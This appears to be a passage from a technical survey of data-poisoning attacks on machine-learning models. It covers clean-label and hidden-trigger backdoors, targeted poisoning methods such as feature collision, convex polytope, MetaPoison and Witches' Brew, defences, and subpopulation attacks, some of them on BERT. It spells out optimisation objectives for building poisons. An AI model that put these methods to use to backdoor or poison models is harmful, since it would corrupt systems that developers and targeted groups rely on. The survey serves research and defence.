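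$$\min_z \|f(z) - f(\tilde{s})\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|z - t\|_\infty < \varepsilon.$$

The constraint limits how much each pixel can change, in most experiments to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, so z still looks like a dog and its label "dog" is correct. When the victim retrains the last layer, the boundary between the classes shifts to put z on the dog side. Images with the real trigger lie near z in feature space, so many of them end up on that side too.

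The main experiment used ten random pairs of ImageNet classes. For each pair, Saha and colleagues added 100 poisoned images to 1,600 clean ones (800 per class), a poisoning rate of about 6%, and retrained the last layer of a network to tell the two classes apart. Accuracy on triggered images from the class the attacker wanted misclassified fell to 43.7%, compared with 98.7% without poisoning. Since there were only two classes, the attack succeeded on the remaining 56.3%. The same number of ordinary BadNets poisons lowered accuracy to 42.4%, so hiding the trigger made the attack only slightly less effective.

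The attack depends on the victim's feature space staying roughly as the attacker expects. When the researchers retrained three layers instead of one, accuracy on triggered images recovered to 64.6%. *Sleeper Agent* (2021) introduced the first hidden-trigger attack that works reliably on networks trained from scratch. The attacker slightly alters target-class images so that their gradient points the same way as the gradient of triggered, mislabelled images. A training step on these correctly labelled images then moves the parameters much as a step on BadNets poison would. Because the gradient depends on the current parameters, the attacker periodically retrains a stand-in for the victim's model while making the poison.

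### A trigger that resembles the target class

The attacks above start with an arbitrary trigger and work to attach it to the target class. Zeng and colleagues instead computed a trigger that already points towards that class. They trained a stand-in model first on public images that suit the victim's task but show other classes (for face recognition, other people's faces), and then on images from the target class. Next they searched for a single faint pattern δ that, when added to any target-class image, makes the stand-in more confident of the correct label t:

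$$\delta^* = \arg\min_\delta \sum_{x \in D_t} \ell(f_{sur}(x + \delta), t)$$

Here $D_t$ is the attacker's set of target-class images, and $f_{sur}$ is the stand-in model. The attacker needs no images from the victim's other classes. For example, someone who contributes photographs of their own face to a shared dataset could carry out the attack without seeing anyone else's.

The table shows their comparison of clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10, each using 25 poisoned images. The two middle columns give the largest change allowed to any pixel, on a scale of 0 to 255.

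| Attack, with correct labels | Change to training images | Change to test images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 255 | 255 | 2.60% |
| Blended pattern | 51 | 51 | 1.40% |
| Turner and colleagues | 16 | 255 | 3.21% |
| Saha and colleagues | 16 | 255 | 4.87% (one source class) |
| *Sleeper Agent* | 16 | 255 | 6.00% (one source class) |
| *Narcissus* | 16 | 48 | 97.36% |

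These figures mainly show how the attacks perform with very little poison, rather than whether they can work at all. Turner and colleagues used at least three times as many poisoned images in their own successful attacks, and Saha and colleagues designed theirs for retraining an existing network. *Narcissus* still has a large advantage, which held on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes. With 50 of the 100,000 images poisoned, its success rate was 85.81%. An ordinary BadNets patch with wrong labels reached only 0.39% there, although it had reached 88.12% on CIFAR-10 at the same poisoning rate.

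### Newer designs

Later work mostly combines these ideas. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes triggers that a generator adapts to each input, triggers spread across an image's frequencies so that no single region stands out, and realistic make-up as a trigger for face recognition. The clean-label attacks it covers include a 2024 method that improves on *Narcissus* by alternately updating the stand-in model and the trigger, and a 2025 method, FFCBA, that can target several classes at once.

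Some developers enlarge their training sets with images from a generative model, and attackers can poison these images too. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) presents an attack that inserts the trigger into the internal representation that the image generator Stable Diffusion turns into a picture. Research on sample-specific triggers has also moved beyond standard test datasets. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025) used an encoder like that of Li, Li and colleagues to attack models from phone apps.

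Abbasi and colleagues still consider visible patches a major practical concern because they are effective and easy to deploy. They also note that less visible triggers are often more likely to fail when someone photographs, resizes or heavily edits the image. An attacker who needs to fool a camera in the street may therefore do better with a sticker than with faint noise.

### Two meanings of "clean-label"

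"Clean-label" means only that the poisoned training images have correct labels. The clean-label attacks in this section are all backdoors, so they still need a trigger at test time, and adding it often alters the input more than the training images were altered. In the hidden-trigger attack of Saha and colleagues, for instance, the poisoned images look ordinary, but the test image carries a visible patch covering nearly 2% of its area.

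Researchers also use "clean-label" for targeted poisoning with correctly labelled images, which needs no trigger. Abbasi and colleagues discuss this kind of poisoning and clean-label backdoors under one heading because they rely on similar methods; the hidden-trigger attack was adapted from an earlier trigger-free one.

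## Clean-label poisoning of a single input, with no trigger

Some attackers cannot alter the input they want misclassified. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email. The retailer cannot insert a trigger into that email, but can add to the filter's training data by sending emails to the people whose mail is used to train it.

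An attacker who controls labels can easily make a network misclassify a chosen target by adding a copy of it to the training data with the wrong label. A network that fits its training data will then give the target that label. Changing the labels of other images can also work. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) shows a handwritten 0 that a linear classifier classifies as a 4 after two training images of 0 are relabelled as 4. A clean-label attacker has to get the same result with correctly labelled examples.

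### Feature collision

The hidden-trigger backdoor of Saha and colleagues grew out of an attack called feature collision, which Shafahi and colleagues introduced. The attacker picks a target image t, such as a particular fish, and a base image b from the class that the network should mistake it for, such as a dog. Writing φ(x) for the position of an image x in feature space, the attacker then looks for the poison

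$$p = \arg\min_x \|\phi(x) - \phi(t)\|^2 + \beta \|x - b\|^2.$$

The first term pulls the poison towards the target in feature space. The second keeps the poison's pixels close to the base image, and β sets the balance between the two.

The search starts at b and alternates two steps. The forward step moves the image downhill on the first term alone, with step size λ:

$$\hat{x}_i = x_{i-1} - \lambda \nabla_x \|\phi(x_{i-1}) - \phi(t)\|^2$$

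The backward step pulls the result back towards the base image:

$$x_i = \frac{\hat{x}_i + \lambda\beta b}{1 + \lambda\beta}$$

This is a weighted average of the two images. If λβ is 0.25, for example, the base image gets a weight of 20%.

The finished poison looks like a dog, but in the network's feature space it lies among the fish, beside the target. As with the hidden-trigger backdoor, retraining the last layer moves the boundary between the classes to put the poison on the dog side. The target is not in the training set, so retraining does nothing to keep it on the fish side. It also ends up on the dog side if it is closer to the poison than the poison is to the new boundary.

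Shafahi and colleagues tested this on InceptionV3, a large image network, by retraining only its last layer to tell dogs from fish, using 900 pictures of each and one poison image. The attack succeeded in all 1,099 trials, each with a different test image as the target. The retrained networks typically misclassified the target with more than 99% confidence. Accuracy on the test set started at 99.5% and fell by 0.2 percentage points on average, and by 0.4 at most. An earlier clean-label attack by Koh and Liang had succeeded 57% of the time on the same task.

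The single poison rotated the boundary by 23 degrees on average, mostly during the first pass through the training data. This large rotation barely affected accuracy, which suggests that many boundaries separate dogs from fish about equally well in this feature space.

Shafahi and colleagues warned that a perfect success rate is not generally possible. Their network's last layer had 2,048 trainable weights and was trained on only 1,801 examples, so it could fit every example exactly, even an outlier. With more data per weight, the clean fish around the poison could outweigh it, and the network might misclassify the poison.

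### Why retraining every layer defeats a single poison

Feature collision exploits a flaw in the frozen layers, which place a picture of a dog among the fish in feature space. Retraining all the layers can correct this flaw. Shafahi and colleagues observed this in a small network trained on CIFAR-10, using a frog as the base image and an airplane as the target. The early layers changed so that the poisoned frog moved back among the other frogs, while the airplane stayed where it was and the final decision boundary hardly moved.

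To make the poison harder to separate from the target, the researchers blended a faint copy of the target into the base image before the search, as Chen and colleagues had done with their triggers. They called this watermarking and usually gave the target a weight of 30%. They used about 50 poisons, each made from a different base image. To classify both the poisons and the target correctly, the network would have to learn features that distinguish the target from 50 varied images that each contain a trace of it. It often failed, and retraining pulled the target into the wrong class along with the poisons. The final boundary again barely moved, so the attack worked differently from the one on the last layer.

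With 50 poisons, about 60% of attempts to make the network classify a bird as a dog succeeded. For airplanes and frogs, the success rate was 53% on randomly chosen targets and 70% on the 50 airplanes that the network had classified correctly but with the least confidence. The attack failed when the researchers left out the watermark or the feature-space search, or made all the poisons from one base image.

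These figures come from conditions that favoured the attack. The network was small, with a clean accuracy of only 74.5%, and had been trained on CIFAR-10 before the poison was added. The watermark was also visible in some of the pictures.

### Surrounding the target

A feature collision depends on one network's feature space. If the victim uses a different network, the poison and the target may be far apart in that network's feature space. An attacker can try to make them collide in several networks at once, but each collision has to match hundreds or thousands of coordinates. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) reports that, to match them, the search often put recognisable parts of the target, such as a fish's tail, into the poison.

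They solved this by surrounding the target with several poisons. The region that a linear classifier assigns to one class is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. If all the poisons are in that region, so is every weighted average of them. Zhu and colleagues proved that every linear classifier that gives the poisons their label will give the target the same label if and only if the target's features are a weighted average of the poisons' features, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. The set of all such averages is a *convex polytope*, which gave the attack its name.

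For k poisons and m stand-in networks with features $\phi^{(1)}, \ldots, \phi^{(m)}$, the attacker solves

$$\min_{p, c} \; \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\|\phi^{(i)}(t) - \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j^{(i)} \phi^{(i)}(p_j)\|^2}{\|\phi^{(i)}(t)\|^2}$$

while limiting how much each pixel may change. The weights c can differ from network to network, so the target may sit anywhere inside the polytope. That leaves more room for error in an unknown network than a collision with a single point.

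In the main experiment, the victim retrained the last layer on 500 CIFAR-10 images, and the attacker altered five ship images so that the network would classify one frog image as a ship. The researchers repeated the attack separately for 50 frog images, using 18 stand-in networks with six architectures. The success rate was near or above 50% on most of the eight victim architectures, two of which were not among the stand-ins. Feature collision did not exceed a 50% success rate on any of the eight.

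When the victim retrained every layer, surrounding the target only in the last hidden layer almost never worked. Surrounding it at several depths of the network raised the success rate above 60% on victims with the same architecture as one of the attacker's stand-in models. GoogLeNet, whose architecture was quite different from theirs, remained hard to attack.

### Simulating the victim's training

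A victim who trains from scratch starts with random parameters, so there is no feature space to aim at in advance. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, therefore returned to the attacker's full optimisation problem, which contains the victim's training run. Instead of working through the whole run, MetaPoison looks only two training steps ahead:

$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \eta \nabla_\theta L(D \cup D_p; \theta_0), \qquad \theta_2 = \theta_1 - \eta \nabla_\theta L(D \cup D_p; \theta_1)$$

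Here L is the training loss. The attacker computes how changing each pixel of the poisons would affect the loss at θ₂ on the target with the attacker's label, then adjusts the pixels to lower that loss.

Poisons made this way for a single network worked only on that network at that stage of training. Huang and colleagues therefore averaged over 24 networks, each at a different stage. Between adjustments to the poisons, every network trained for one more pass through the data. Any network that finished training restarted from new random parameters, so the poisons had to work at every stage and from many starting points.

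With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, MetaPoison succeeded 40% to 90% of the time on networks trained from scratch, depending on the architecture and the pair of classes. Feature collision never succeeded in this setting. When the victim retrained an existing network instead, MetaPoison reached 100% with about 25 poisons among 50,000 images and needed no watermark. It succeeded less often on Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that hides its architecture and training method from users. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, slightly more than 15% of attacks succeeded there, or three or four of the 20 models trained.

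Because the attacker directly optimises the final outcome, the poisons do not have to come from the class the attacker wants the network to assign to the target. In one test, Huang and colleagues altered pictures of birds so that the network would fail to recognise a particular bird, much as people might upload altered photographs of themselves to avoid recognition later. This worked in all 20 networks they trained, though they poisoned 10% of the dataset.

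### Matching gradients

MetaPoison was too slow for large datasets. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) estimated that poisoning ImageNet with it would take more than 500 days on one graphics processor. Their method took less than four hours.

They made correctly labelled images whose combined gradient points the same way as that of the target with the wrong label, the same idea that *Sleeper Agent* uses for backdoors. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the loss on the target with the attacker's label, and $g_p$ the sum of the gradients on the poisons with their correct labels. The attacker adjusts the poisons' pixels, within a fixed limit, to minimise

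$$B = 1 - \frac{\langle g_t, g_p \rangle}{\|g_t\| \, \|g_p\|}.$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so B is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions. B does not depend on the gradients' lengths, which is useful because those vary greatly during training.

Geiping and colleagues proved that if the training gradient stays sufficiently aligned with $g_t$ and the steps are small enough, ordinary training also lowers the loss on the attacker's label. The attacker aligns the gradients for only one set of parameters, those of an already trained network, so the proof does not guarantee that the attack works. In the run they measured, however, the alignment stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data, whereas it turned negative in training on clean data.

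Their main result was the first successful targeted poisoning of networks trained from scratch on the full ImageNet dataset. They altered 0.05% of the images, or about 640, changing each pixel value by no more than 8 on the 255-point scale. They tried this on ten targets, training one ResNet-18, a standard image network, for each, and the network misclassified its target in eight of the ten cases.

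On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the data poisoned and pixel changes of up to 16, the attack succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 42.5% for MetaPoison and 1.25% for the feature-collision objective. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to MetaPoison, which was tuned for smaller pixel changes combined with a slight colour shift.

The attacker also has to anticipate that the victim may randomly crop and flip the training images. Poisons made without these changes succeeded every time when the victim didn't use them either, but only 32.5% of the time when the victim did. Applying the same random changes while making the poisons raised the lower rate to 91%. Google's service was again harder to attack. Even with pixel changes of up to 32, the attacker's label came first in only one of five runs, though it was among the top five every time.

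### Filtering by nearest neighbours

Feature collision and the convex polytope share a weakness: they put images with one label among images with another. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, used this to find the poisons before training. Their filter works as follows:

1. Run every training image through a network and record its position in feature space.
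2. For each image, find the k nearest other images.
3. Find the most common label among them.
4. Discard the image if its own label is different.

A poisoned dog image among the fish has mostly fish for neighbours, so the filter removes it unless k is so small that other poisons make up most of the neighbours. Setting k to more than twice the number of poisons prevents them from forming a majority. The defender doesn't know that number but can choose a large k. Peri and colleagues recommend between one and two times the number of images in a class. If k is much larger, the neighbours of a good image include many images from other classes, and the filter discards good images.

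| Attack | k | Poisons removed | Clean images removed | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision, 50 poisons each | 5,000 | 799 of 800 | 0.6% | 100% |
| Convex polytope, 5 poisons each | 50 | 510 of 510 | 4.3% | 100% |

Peri and colleagues counted only attacks that had succeeded without the nearest-neighbour filter. A simpler filter, which discards the images farthest from the centre of their class, removed nearly all the polytope poisons but only 395 of the 800 feature-collision poisons. The nearest-neighbour filter worked less well when the target's class had less than about 70% as many images as the other classes, because the poisons then had too few correctly placed neighbours. They fixed this by copying images from the smaller class until the classes were equal in size.

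The test favoured the defender in two ways. The network that supplied the feature space had been trained on clean data, which a developer who trains from scratch on suspect data may not have. The attackers also did not try to evade the filter. Peri and colleagues say the filter may work less well on poisons that do not cluster around the target. MetaPoison produces such poisons. Huang and colleagues plotted them and found that they lay outside the target's class.

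Witches' Brew poisons are also hard to detect as outliers. Geiping and colleagues ran an outlier filter on a class in which 2,000 of the 5,000 images were poisoned. Of the 500 images it removed, 248 were poisons, compared with about 200 expected from a random choice. Differentially private training, which limits the influence of any single example and adds noise to the gradients, worked better, but reducing the attack's success rate below 15% lowered clean accuracy by over 20 points.

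### A standardised comparison

The attacks' published success rates were measured on different networks and datasets, with different pixel limits. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues first reproduced the original conditions of the two older attacks, then changed one thing at a time, running 100 trials for each test. The table gives the success rates as percentages.

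| Condition | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the original experiment | 92 | 88 |
| Pixel changes limited to 8 | 7 | 80 |
| Victim uses a ResNet-18 | 4 | 88 (already used) |
| Victim's architecture unknown to the attacker | 4 | 16 |
| Pretraining on a different dataset | 16 | 100 |
| Usual training method, with random crops and flips | 51 | 12 |
| Target image mirrored | 7 | 40 |

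(The paper's main text gives 19%, but its appendix gives 12%.) Feature collision depended heavily on the original experiment's small network and unlimited pixel changes. The convex polytope attack worked better with larger networks and limited pixel changes. It even improved when the victim's pretraining data differed from the data for the new task, as is normal in transfer learning. It failed mostly when the attacker did not know the architecture or the victim used ordinary training methods.

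These attacks often failed when the image was mirrored, which matters for physical objects. An attacker who wants a camera to miss a particular car does not know exactly what picture the camera will take. This is less of a problem for a backdoor attacker, because the trigger can work on many different pictures.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also showed that a poisoning rate does not fully describe the attacker's budget. They kept the rate at 1% while increasing the training set from 500 to 50,000 images. The success rate of the convex polytope attack fell from 100% to 26%, while that of feature collision rose from 46% to 78%.

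They then tested the attacks under the same rules, with pixel changes of at most 8 and 1% of the data poisoned. The CIFAR-10 results, in per cent, include Bullseye Polytope, a 2020 refinement that tries to place the target at the centre of the polytope.

| Attack | Last layer retrained, known network | Last layer retrained, unknown network | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22 | 7 | 1.3 |
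| Convex polytope | 33 | 7 | 0.7 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 |
| Witches' Brew | not tested | not tested | 26 |

Only Witches' Brew posed much of a threat to networks trained from scratch on this dataset, and its success rate varied widely around the average. It succeeded 45% of the time on the architecture that the attacker had used to make the poisons and 8% of the time on VGG11, an older design. Geiping and colleagues later raised the figure for VGG11 to 35% by making the poisons with several architectures at once. On the harder Tiny-ImageNet, Bullseye Polytope also worked against networks trained from scratch. It succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 32% for Witches' Brew, but 25 trials are too few to say which is better.

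### Targeted poisoning since 2025

Recent studies still use these attacks as standard tests. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, ran the Witches' Brew method on 100 CIFAR-10 airplanes and tried to get each one misclassified as each of the nine other classes. The average success rate was 79%, but few attacks were near that figure. About 59% of the 900 attacks succeeded in all eight training runs, and about 17% succeeded in fewer than 40% of the runs. In both groups, the attacker knew the victim's training data, architecture and training method.

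A developer can predict much of this variation without running an attack. Xu and colleagues trained clean networks from many random starting points and recorded how often they classified each test image correctly over the course of training. Attacks succeeded about 94% of the time on images that the networks classified inconsistently. On images they classified reliably, the success rate was as low as 47%, depending on the class. This agrees with the earlier finding that low-confidence airplanes were easier to attack. A developer can use this method to identify and protect vulnerable images, but only among images the developer already has, which may not include the attacker's target.

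Detection has improved too. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) reports that a statistical test detected Witches' Brew poisoning on CIFAR-10. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) assume that an investigator has confirmed a few training images as poisoned and a few as clean. Their filter compares every other image with these examples in the feature space of a network trained on separate data, and discards those that resemble the poisons more than the clean images. Against feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10, it found at least 480 of 500 poisons and discarded less than 2% of the training data. After filtering, at most 5% of attacks succeeded.

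The first few poisons may be the hardest to find. Han and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of the poisoned images that had altered pixels but correct labels.

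## Subpopulation poisoning: attacks on a natural group of inputs

Targeted poisoning aims at a specific input that the attacker already has. Some attackers instead want to affect a kind of input, such as one type of street sign or job applicants from one demographic group, and don't have the inputs the model will receive. Jagielski and colleagues designed the subpopulation attack for this situation. Their attacker does not see the training set or alter test inputs, but has similar data and enough computing power to train a comparable model. The attacker also knows the victim model's architecture, but not its trained parameters.

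### The filter function and two kinds of damage

The attacker defines the group with a filter function F, which returns 1 for inputs in the group and 0 for all others. Let f be the model that clean training produces and $f_p$ the model that training on poisoned data produces. The *target damage* is the rise in error inside the group:

$$\Pr[f_p(x) \neq y \mid F(x) = 1] - \Pr[f(x) \neq y \mid F(x) = 1]$$

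The *collateral damage* is the same difference for inputs with F(x) = 0. If poisoning raises the error from 10% to 60% inside the group and from 10% to 11% outside it, the target damage is 50 points and the collateral damage is 1 point. The attacker wants high target damage and low collateral damage with few poisoned examples. Jagielski and colleagues measured both on test examples the attacker had never seen, so an attack counted only if it generalized to new members of the group.

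An attack is targeted poisoning if F selects a single input, and an availability attack if F selects every input, which leaves no other inputs to suffer collateral damage. Subpopulation attacks lie in between. A backdoor doesn't fit on this scale because its targets do not occur naturally. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) calls triggered inputs an "adversarially constructed subpopulation", meaning that the attacker creates the group by adding the trigger.

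### Choosing a group and making the poison

Jagielski and colleagues gave the attacker two ways to choose a group. FeatureMatch uses annotations, such as the age and race of the people in a set of photographs, and selects every example with a given combination. ClusterMatch needs no annotations:

1. Train a stand-in model on the attacker's own data.
2. Record each example's position in the model's feature space and compress it to 10 coordinates.
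3. Sort the examples into 100 clusters of nearby points.
4. Pick one cluster, and let F return 1 for any input that lies closer to its centre than to the centre of any other cluster.

The clusters do not always match a category a person would name. One cluster of faces consisted mostly of older white men, while another mixed bearded men with men who had darker skin or stood in darker surroundings. The attacker needs a group that the model can separate from other inputs, because otherwise the damage spreads to them. On CIFAR-10, attacking clusters in feature space caused an average target damage of 32.7 points over the five worst-hit groups, compared with 18.7 points for clusters of raw pixels.

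The attacker takes examples of the group from data similar to the training data, gives them all the same wrong label and adds them to the training set. The inputs are ordinary, but the wrong labels make this a dirty-label attack. The amount of poison, α, is the number of added examples divided by the number of group members already in the training set. At α = 1, about half of the group's labels are wrong, and at α = 2, about two thirds are.

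### Results on images, faces, census data and film reviews

Jagielski and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 and three other datasets. UTKFace contains photographs of faces, which the model classified by gender. UCI Adult contains census records, from which the model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The IMDB dataset contains film reviews, which the language model BERT classified as positive or negative. The table gives the target damage of ClusterMatch in percentage points for the worst-hit group, and the averages for the five and ten worst-hit groups.

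| Data and model | α = 1, worst group | Worst 5 | Worst 10 | α = 2, worst group | Worst 5 | Worst 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network trained from scratch | 34.8 | 32.7 | 29.7 | 53.5 | 48.0 | 41.8 |
| CIFAR-10, large network, all layers retrained | 73.8 | 61.6 | 51.8 | 74.2 | 62.7 | 51.1 |
| UTKFace, last layer retrained | 22.2 | 13.2 | 12.8 | 55.6 | 33.5 | 29.4 |
| UTKFace, all layers retrained | 50.0 | 38.5 | 32.9 | 45.5 | 43.2 | 40.5 |
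| UCI Adult, small network | 37.5 | 34.3 | 24.0 | 66.7 | 36.7 | 22.4 |
| IMDB, only BERT's top layers retrained | 4.9 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 20.3 | 6.1 | 3.6 |
| IMDB, all of BERT retrained | 20.4 | 12.9 | 8.0 | 50.6 | 30.3 | 20.6 |

The paper's introduction highlights two of the best cases. It reports a 74% error on one CIFAR-10 group with 126 poisons, about 0.5% of the training set, though the detailed results list this figure as the rise in error. With 29 poisons, the attack raised the error on one group of faces by 50 points. Over the ten worst-affected groups in each experiment, the average rise was about 52 and 33 points, respectively.

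Even those averages make the attack look more effective than it is. The researchers ranked the groups by measured damage, so the worst ten are roughly the most damaged tenth of 100 clusters, and they did not report an average over all of them. For film reviews, they tested only a sample of clusters to save time. Chance also inflates the results at the top of such a ranking. A group with 29 training faces has about 25 faces in the test set, so a 50-point rise amounts to about a dozen pictures.

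At α = 1, collateral damage averaged over the worst five groups was about 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 and UCI Adult, about half a point or less on film reviews, and 2.9 points for the fully retrained face network. For the face network, that meant roughly 175 extra mistakes outside a target group, compared with roughly 13 inside it, because each of the five groups had only about 33 test faces. A developer could notice the extra mistakes by comparing the network with a clean model.

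FeatureMatch usually did less damage than ClusterMatch, but it targets groups that an attacker might have a reason to choose. At α = 2, accuracy on Black women whose education ended with high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7% in the census data. In the face data, accuracy on one age band of Latino and Middle Eastern people fell from 100% to 60%. That drop was exactly 40 points at all three values of α that the researchers tried, possibly because the group had only a handful of test pictures. The face network received only pixels, so it must have learned features related to race and age while training to recognise gender.

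The attack did much more damage when the attacker knew the victim's architecture. When Jagielski and colleagues chose the CIFAR-10 clusters with a different network from the victim's, the average target damage over the worst five groups at α = 1 fell from 61.6 to 15.7 points, and doubling the amount of poison barely changed it.

### Refining the poison with gradients

For images, the attacker can also adjust the pixels of the relabelled examples. Jagielski and colleagues assumed that the victim takes a single training step on the poisoned data, and changed the pixels over 50 rounds to make that step do the most harm to the model's predictions on the target group. They set no limit on how visible the changes could be. On ten groups of faces with only the last layer retrained, the method raised the average target damage at α = 1 from 8.4 to 15.5 points and took about 40 seconds. Influence functions,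 an older method that also accounts for the curvature of the loss around the trained parameters, reached 38.6 points but took 5.4 hours. When the victim retrained all the layers, the quick method did 18.2 points of damage, less than the 23.5 from relabelling alone, and influence functions were too slow to run.

Clustering can help targeted poisoning too. Witches' Brew attacks on 30 images at once succeeded on 13.4% of the images when they came from one cluster and on 7.2% when they were random members of a class.

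### Models that cannot resist the attack

Jagielski and colleagues proved that a certain kind of learner has no defence against subpopulation poisoning. The theorem assumes that:

- the data consist of k groups that do not overlap, and the learner knows which group each example belongs to;
- there are two classes, and the learner gives every member of a group the same label;
- the learner chooses that label by looking only at the labels inside the group, and takes the one that makes the fewest mistakes there.

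The last condition makes the learner *locally dependent*. An attacker can take the smallest group, which has at most n/k of the n training examples, and add a copy of each member with the opposite label. The group then has equally many examples of each label, and the learner can do no better than guess because nothing in the data shows which half is genuine. One more poisoned example puts the wrong label in the majority.

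If the groups differ in size, the attack can succeed with far fewer poisons. Let w be the smallest group's share of the underlying population. Fewer than 2wn poisons are enough with probability at least $1 - e^{-wn/3}$. (The paper has a 2 in place of the 3, but the standard form of the inequality it uses gives 3.) Suppose there are five groups and 1,000 examples, and the smallest group makes up 1% of the population. It will have about 10 members and almost never more than 20, so 20 poisons will nearly always be enough, compared with 200 under the n/k bound.

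Vitaly Feldman had earlier shown that several familiar methods are locally dependent. These include nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an input by a vote of the closest training examples, and mixture models, which treat the data as a set of clusters. Feldman conjectured from experiments that neural networks are too. Other researchers had proved something similar for certain wide, shallow networks, but it remains a conjecture for deep networks in general.

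The attack's results suggest that deep networks are only partly local. At α = 2 the theorem's learner would misclassify every member of the group, but no group in the experiments fell to 0% accuracy. A network uses the same features for many groups, so correctly labelled examples outside the target group can still make its predictions within the group more accurate. The theorem also doesn't account for human help. A developer with trustworthy labels for a few members of the group could tell which half of the training labels was genuine, but would first have to know which groups to check.

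Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *Fragile Giants*, replaced the all-or-nothing condition with a graded one. A two-class learner is δ-local if, for every training example, the probability that it predicts a given class is within δ of that probability's average over the example's group. They proved that when δ = 0, meaning complete local dependence, an attacker who can flip existing labels can defeat the learner on any group, not only the smallest. They expect a small δ to have much the same effect, which is plausible but unproved.

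### Why some groups are easier to attack

Groups differ widely in how much poison it takes to make a model misclassify them, as single images did in the experiments of Xu and colleagues. Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) looked for the reason in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, using linear support vector machines, which divide two classes with a flat boundary. They defined a group's difficulty as the smallest number of poisoned examples that made the model misclassify half of the group, divided by the size of the clean training set.

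*Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020) describes an attack in which the attacker first chooses a complete model that fails on the group, then adds poisoned training points that pull the victim's model towards it. The choice of target model greatly affects how many poisoned points are needed. In one example, 87 were enough when the target fitted the clean data well, but a poorly fitting target required 647, because many of the points went into reproducing errors unrelated to the group.

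Rose and colleagues began with 1,430 artificial datasets of points on a plane. Nearly every group was easy to attack when the two classes overlapped heavily, but difficulty varied much more when the classes were well separated, ranging from about 5% to 36% in one such dataset. Neither the group's size nor the clean model's accuracy or loss on it explained the variation.

The best predictor was the *loss difference*. This is the smallest loss on the clean data that a model can have while misclassifying at least half of the group, minus the clean model's loss. When the difference is small, the decision boundary can move past the group without misclassifying many other points. If other correctly labelled points surround the group, any boundary that misclassifies the group also misclassifies them, and the attacker has to add enough poison to outweigh them.

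The loss difference also predicted difficulty in the census data, across 2,736 groups that the clean model did not already mostly misclassify. A plain description of the group predicted difficulty much less well. Among women in clerical jobs, those listed as "not in family" had a difficulty of 0.07 (about 1,100 poisons), while those listed as "unmarried" had a difficulty of 0.02 (about 310). The two groups were similar in size, and the clean model classified both perfectly.

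Rose and colleagues tested only linear models. The final layer of a deep network is linear too, so the same geometry may apply in its feature space, at least if the other layers stay fixed. If they change during training, the poison can also change where the group lies in that space.

### Whether larger models are more susceptible

Larger models suffered more damage in Jagielski and colleagues' experiments, but they usually also differed from the smaller ones in how they were trained. Gupta and colleagues tested size more directly, with 1,626 poisoning experiments on models of similar design. They flipped the labels of existing examples in annotated groups, changing half of a group's labels at α = 1 and two thirds at α = 2. The table shows how much higher the average target damage was for the largest model than for the smallest.

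| Dataset | Models, from smallest to largest | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Adult (census records) | Logistic regression to multi-layer networks | 82% | 89% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | BERT Tiny to DistilBERT | 27% | 45% |
| CelebA (photographs of celebrities) | ResNet-18 to ResNet-101 | 0% | 22% |

These are relative differences, so 82% does not mean 82 percentage points. Gupta and colleagues attribute the trend to the flexibility of larger models. On artificial data, a large network's decision boundary bent around the poisoned group, while a simple model's boundary hardly moved because correctly labelled points nearby constrained it.

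Model size mattered most for medium-sized groups. On 314 non-toxic comments that mentioned Buddhism, the attack lowered the accuracy of BERT Tiny by 2 points and that of the larger BERT Medium by 82. On the largest groups, the models differed by only a point or two at α = 2, because so many wrong labels changed the predictions of even the simple models. Accuracy on the smallest groups fell little in any model, by an average of 4 points for comments and 9 for faces.

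That last result seems to conflict with the successful attacks by Jagielski and colleagues on small clusters of faces, but the two studies chose their groups differently. The network already represents the inputs in a feature-space cluster similarly, so a few wrong labels can affect all of them. People who share only an annotated hair colour and age may be scattered across feature space. Gupta and colleagues make a similar point about their datasets. Damage was greatest in the census data, where the features that defined a group were part of the input, and least in the photographs, where the network had to infer them.

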